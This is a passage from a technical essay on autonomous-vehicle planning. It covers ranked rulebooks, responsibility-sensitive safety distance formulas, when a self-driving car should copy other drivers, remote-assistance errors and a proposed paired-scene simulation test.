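The car waits because the planner never uses the 90,000. A rulebook can still allow sensible rule-breaking. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car that can't stop in time crosses a double line to avoid an obstacle, because avoiding a collision ranks higher than respecting the line.

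Deciding where to rank the copying rule is harder. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the lowest priority never reverses a preference that the other rules have already settled. Ranking the copying rule last is therefore safe, but it makes the rule nearly useless. If the sensors miss the stalled car, both plans tie on collisions, the lane-keeping rule settles the choice in favour of going straight before the copying rule applies, and the car crashes.

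If copying ranks above lane-keeping, the car swerves when other drivers do, but it also copies drivers who barely agree, because a strict order puts even weak agreement ahead of any amount of lane-keeping. The copying rule would probably need a threshold so that it applies only when agreement is strong. The rule could then rank above staying in the centre of the lane and below speed limits, traffic signals and stopping for school buses.

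Censi and colleagues also suggest learning some lower-ranked settings from local drivers, such as how much room to leave beside an obstacle. They claim that this never compromises safety, even if the data is malicious, because the safety rules take priority. That seems right for hazards the car detects, but a rule against collisions can't protect a car from something its sensors have missed.

Strict ranking also takes a lot of computing, because the planner has to solve a separate problem for each level. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) approximates strict ranking with four tiers of penalties: safety, regulations, comfort and efficiency. The weights differ so much between tiers that the planner usually gives up comfort before safety. The planner took a median of 28 milliseconds to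 find a plan. It also records how far it relaxed each tier's rules, which would help investigators see whether following other drivers had caused a mistake.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested their system in 150 simulated scenes from Waymo's recordings. Averaged over sixteen safety and traffic rules, it complied almost exactly as often as the recorded human drivers. But it obeyed the speed limit 2.3 percentage points less often and stayed on drivable surfaces 2.9 points less often, mostly in the hardest scenes. They acknowledge that a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh safety. A copying term would therefore need a cap here too.

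A rulebook can also include instructions from the police. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark of questions about conflicting traffic rules, ranks people directing traffic above traffic lights, signs and road markings. That ranking would have favoured staying behind the patrol cars on Interstate 280, if the car had recognised what they were doing.

Even correct priorities don't guarantee correct behaviour. Waymo's school-bus update ranked waiting for the bus above making way for it, but the violations continued. Reuters reports that NHTSA's November inquiry into the update covers 2,895 vehicles.

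Engineers can't simply insert a ranked rule into a network that learned to drive from recordings. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) notes that such systems usually follow traffic rules only implicitly or through a filter that checks their finished plans.

*Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) presents a stronger version of this check. It takes a rough path from any planner and computes a new one that keeps the car on the road and clear of other road users. In 1,602 simulated scenes, it cut an imitation-trained planner's front collisions from 0.063 per scene to 0.008. The average distance travelled also fell, from 214 metres to 136, so the car was safer partly because it drove less. The program could stop a car that followed its leader towards a visible obstacle. It wouldn't stop the car from following a leader through a red light at an empty junction, because its limits cover only the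 road and other road users.

### A minimum distance

Responsibility-sensitive safety sets a hard limit on how close the car may get to other vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, base it on five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way by force, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. For a car behind another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

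$$d_{\min}=v\,t_r+\tfrac{1}{2}a\,t_r^2+\frac{(v+a\,t_r)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_{\text{ahead}}^2}{2b_{\text{ahead}}}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $t_r$ its response time, $a$ the most it might accelerate before responding, and $b$ the braking it can guarantee. The vehicle ahead is travelling at $v_{\text{ahead}}$ and brakes no harder than $b_{\text{ahead}}$. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

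Suppose the car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 30 metres per second. The car takes half a second to respond, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and can then guarantee braking at 5 metres per second squared. The vehicle ahead might brake at 8. The minimum distance is then $15 + 0.25 + 96.1 - 56.25$, or about 55 metres. If the gap becomes smaller than this, the car has to brake after its response time until the gap is safe again, however many other drivers are tailgating.

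Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a car that follows this rule never hits the one ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer program to check the proof for movement along the lane. The formula uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions. If both vehicles braked equally hard and the car behind didn't accelerate first, 15 metres would be enough.

But 55 metres is enough only if the vehicle ahead needs some distance to stop. If it swerves and reveals a stalled car, the last term disappears and the minimum becomes 111 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that treating every vehicle ahead as stationary would prevent a normal flow of traffic. Their rule about poor visibility is meant to cover hidden hazards, but if a car kept 111 metres back on a busy highway, other drivers would constantly pull into the gap.

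A similar formula for oncoming traffic determines whether the car can safely pull out in the parked-truck scene. Suppose the car would be doing 10 metres per second in the wrong lane and could guarantee braking at 5 metres per second squared, while the oncoming driver is doing 15 metres per second and would brake at 3 metres per second squared. If both have the same response time and possible acceleration as before, they must stay at least 68 metres apart, whether or not three leaders have just pulled out.

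The minimum-distance formula depends on perception. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* notes that if the sensors miss the vehicle ahead, nothing guarantees that the car won't hit it. So the minimum distance prevents dangerous copying near vehicles the car can detect, but it can't replace copying when the sensors have missed something.

The right distance also depends on the weather. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to judge the road surface and visibility from a camera, then adjusts the limits. On its simulated snow, the car can brake at only about 2 metres per second squared. If the vehicle ahead might still brake at 8, the right distance rises from 55 metres to about 204.

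They ran 54 simulated trips in which the vehicle ahead braked hard to a stop. The car succeeded in 81.5% of them with fixed limits and in all of them with adaptive limits. On snow, the fixed version succeeded only half the time, mostly because it slid out of its lane. The comparison may overstate the adaptive version's advantage, because the researchers trained its vision model on scenes from the same simulator. The result also suggests that a car copying a leader's swerve or speed may lack the grip to do so.

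### Following only some of the time

Engineers could also let the car follow other drivers only when it can't see the road itself, only when following means slowing down, or only after its sensors detect a reason to. The table shows what each restriction would probably do if the car had no other safeguards.

| Scene | Only when it can't see | Only towards caution | Only after its sensors find a reason |
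|---|---|---|---|
| A truck hides a stalled car, and leaders swerve | Swerves | Slows, but may hit it | Waits for a view, perhaps too long |
| The stalled car is in plain view, but the software misses it | Crashes | Slows, but may hit it | Crashes |
| Drivers make way for an ambulance | Doesn't make way | Slows, but stays in the lane | Makes way only if it knows the rule |
| Leaders take an exit | Stays on its route | Stays on its route | Stays on its route |
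| Drivers pass a stopped school bus | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Police hold back traffic | May try to pass | Stays back | Stays back only if it recognises the police |

(The exit and school-bus rows assume that the car has a clear view.)

A car can reasonably follow other drivers only where its view is blocked, because it can calculate which parts of the road are hidden. Itkina and colleagues' method uses evidence from other drivers only in those parts. But a model that fails to detect a stalled car may still assign high confidence to an empty road, so its own uncertainty is a poor guide to when the car should follow others.

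Following only towards caution is the most attractive restriction, because most of the dangerous copying discussed so far involves going when the car should wait. For speed, the change to the formula is simple. If $v$ is the car's speed and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the other drivers' speeds, all on the scale the cohesion formula uses, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\max(0,\;v-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2+0.01}$$

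The penalty applies only when a car drives faster than the traffic. This would have kept the Waymo behind the police traffic break, and it doesn't reward a car for speeding, running a red light or following a truck into deep water.

The main drawback is that it rules out a swerve the car needs. In the earlier example, a car doing 30 metres per second could get past a stalled car 45 metres ahead by copying the swerve. If it only brakes, it hits the stalled car at about 19 metres per second, even if it responds in a fifth of a second. That crash is serious, although it has about 60% less energy than one at full speed.

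Stopping can also be dangerous or obstructive. A car that stops in a live lane because nearby cars have stopped may be hit from behind, and one that stops behind a row of parked vans may wait indefinitely. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) describes robotaxis that froze and blocked other cars when a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. The robotaxis could usefully have followed human drivers taking turns at the junctions, but a car under this restriction ignores anyone who moves off.

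It is also safer to define "caution" narrowly, as only slowing or stopping. Giving way can be dangerous, as it was when Waymo's cars passed school buses because they were trying to get out of the way.

### Asking for confirmation

If a car follows other drivers only when its own sensors confirm a reason for their behaviour, it is protected from copying their mistakes, but this fails when the sensors miss a real reason. A better approach is to use other drivers' behaviour to decide where the car should check more closely.

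In the earlier Bayesian example, two independent swerves make an obstacle 95% likely. The software could then re-examine that stretch of road with a more sensitive setting, which might catch 99% of obstacles but raise false alarms on 10% of clear roads. If it finds something, the chance rises above 99%. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 19%, which is too low to justify a violent swerve but easily high enough to slow down. (These rates are invented, and repeated readings from one camera may share the same fault.)

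A remote human could recognise causes that the software can't, but might need ten seconds to look at the video and answer. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 300 metres in that time, so remote assistance is more useful for cars that have already stopped.

The car in Austin had stopped, but it still drove past the school bus after an agent wrongly answered "No".

A car should treat such an answer as evidence about the signals, not as permission to pass. Suppose its software is 95% sure that the signals are active, and agents give the wrong answer 5% of the time. After one agent answers "No", there is still a 50% chance that they are active, which is far too high to drive past children. A second agent's "No" would lower the chance to 5%, but only if the two agents make their mistakes independently. They may not, because both might be looking at the same unclear video.

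A sensible rule would let remote staff stop the car at any time, but let them send it past a school bus only if the car's own sensors also show that the bus's signals are off. The drawback is that a car with a faulty reading might wait until somebody arrives to move it.

### A test with paired scenes

Researchers have published and tested versions of ranked rules, minimum distances and checks on finished plans, but none of those tests included a reward for copying. The changes to the formula and the limits on when a car should follow other drivers are inferences from arithmetic and past incidents. Testing them requires some scenes where copying is right and some where it is wrong.

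Copying was wrong in only one of the original four scenarios. A fairer test would put a helpful leader and a misleading one in the same scene:

| What the leaders do | Copying is right | Copying is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars move right | They are avoiding a stalled car that the sensors miss | They are taking an exit |
| Three cars pull out around a parked truck | The oncoming lane is still clear | An oncoming car has arrived |
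| The car ahead sets off at a traffic light | The light has turned green | The light is still red |
| Cars drive past a school bus | Its signals are off | Its signals are on |
| Cars drive across the lane markings at roadworks | The open lane runs that way | They have strayed into a closed lane |
| A truck drives through water | The water is shallow | The water is too deep for a car |
| Vehicles stand still ahead | Police are holding them back | They are parked delivery vans |

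The leaders should move identically in both versions, so that the car can't pass by reacting to an accidental difference in their driving. The car passes a pair only if it behaves acceptably in both versions. A car that always copies the leaders fails every pair, as does one that never copies them. A car that decides by coin toss in each version passes about a quarter of the pairs.

The car can behave acceptably without immediately choosing to copy or ignore the leaders. When three cars ahead move right, it could slow down enough to see whether they return to the lane. Each pair also needs a run without leaders for comparison, as in the traffic-light test proposed earlier.

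*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) provides most of the tools for building such a test. It combines 19 ranked driving rules with short programs that each generate many versions of a scene, for example by varying speeds and distances. A paired test could also vary the number of leaders, how closely they agree and whether they run the same software. The scenes in *ScenicRules* include near-accidents reconstructed from collision reports, and the Austin and Interstate 280 incidents could be reconstructed similarly.

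Their scoring method would help too. If $m$ rules rank below a given rule, breaking it adds $2^m$ penalty points. With four rules in strict order, a collision adds 8 points and breaking the other three rules adds only $4+2+1=7$, so a car can't make up for hitting someone by driving smoothly.

The score shouldn't reward a car for matching a recorded human driver. In tests by Hajieghrary and colleagues, the planner did about as well as the recorded drivers on safety and traffic rules overall, but scored 10.1 percentage points lower on two rules that measured how closely it kept to those drivers' paths. In a test of how a car follows other drivers, such rules would reward the habit researchers want to examine.

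To be 95% confident that a car fails less than 1% of the time in one version of a scene, researchers need about 300 runs without a failure. Seven pairs of versions would take 4,200 runs, plus the runs without leaders. That is practical in a simulator.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that engineers can tune a car to pass known scenarios without making it safe in others. Researchers should therefore keep some pairs secret until the software is finished. They should also check the simulated drivers against recordings of real ones, because a simulator that makes leaders too consistent would make copying look more reliable than it is.
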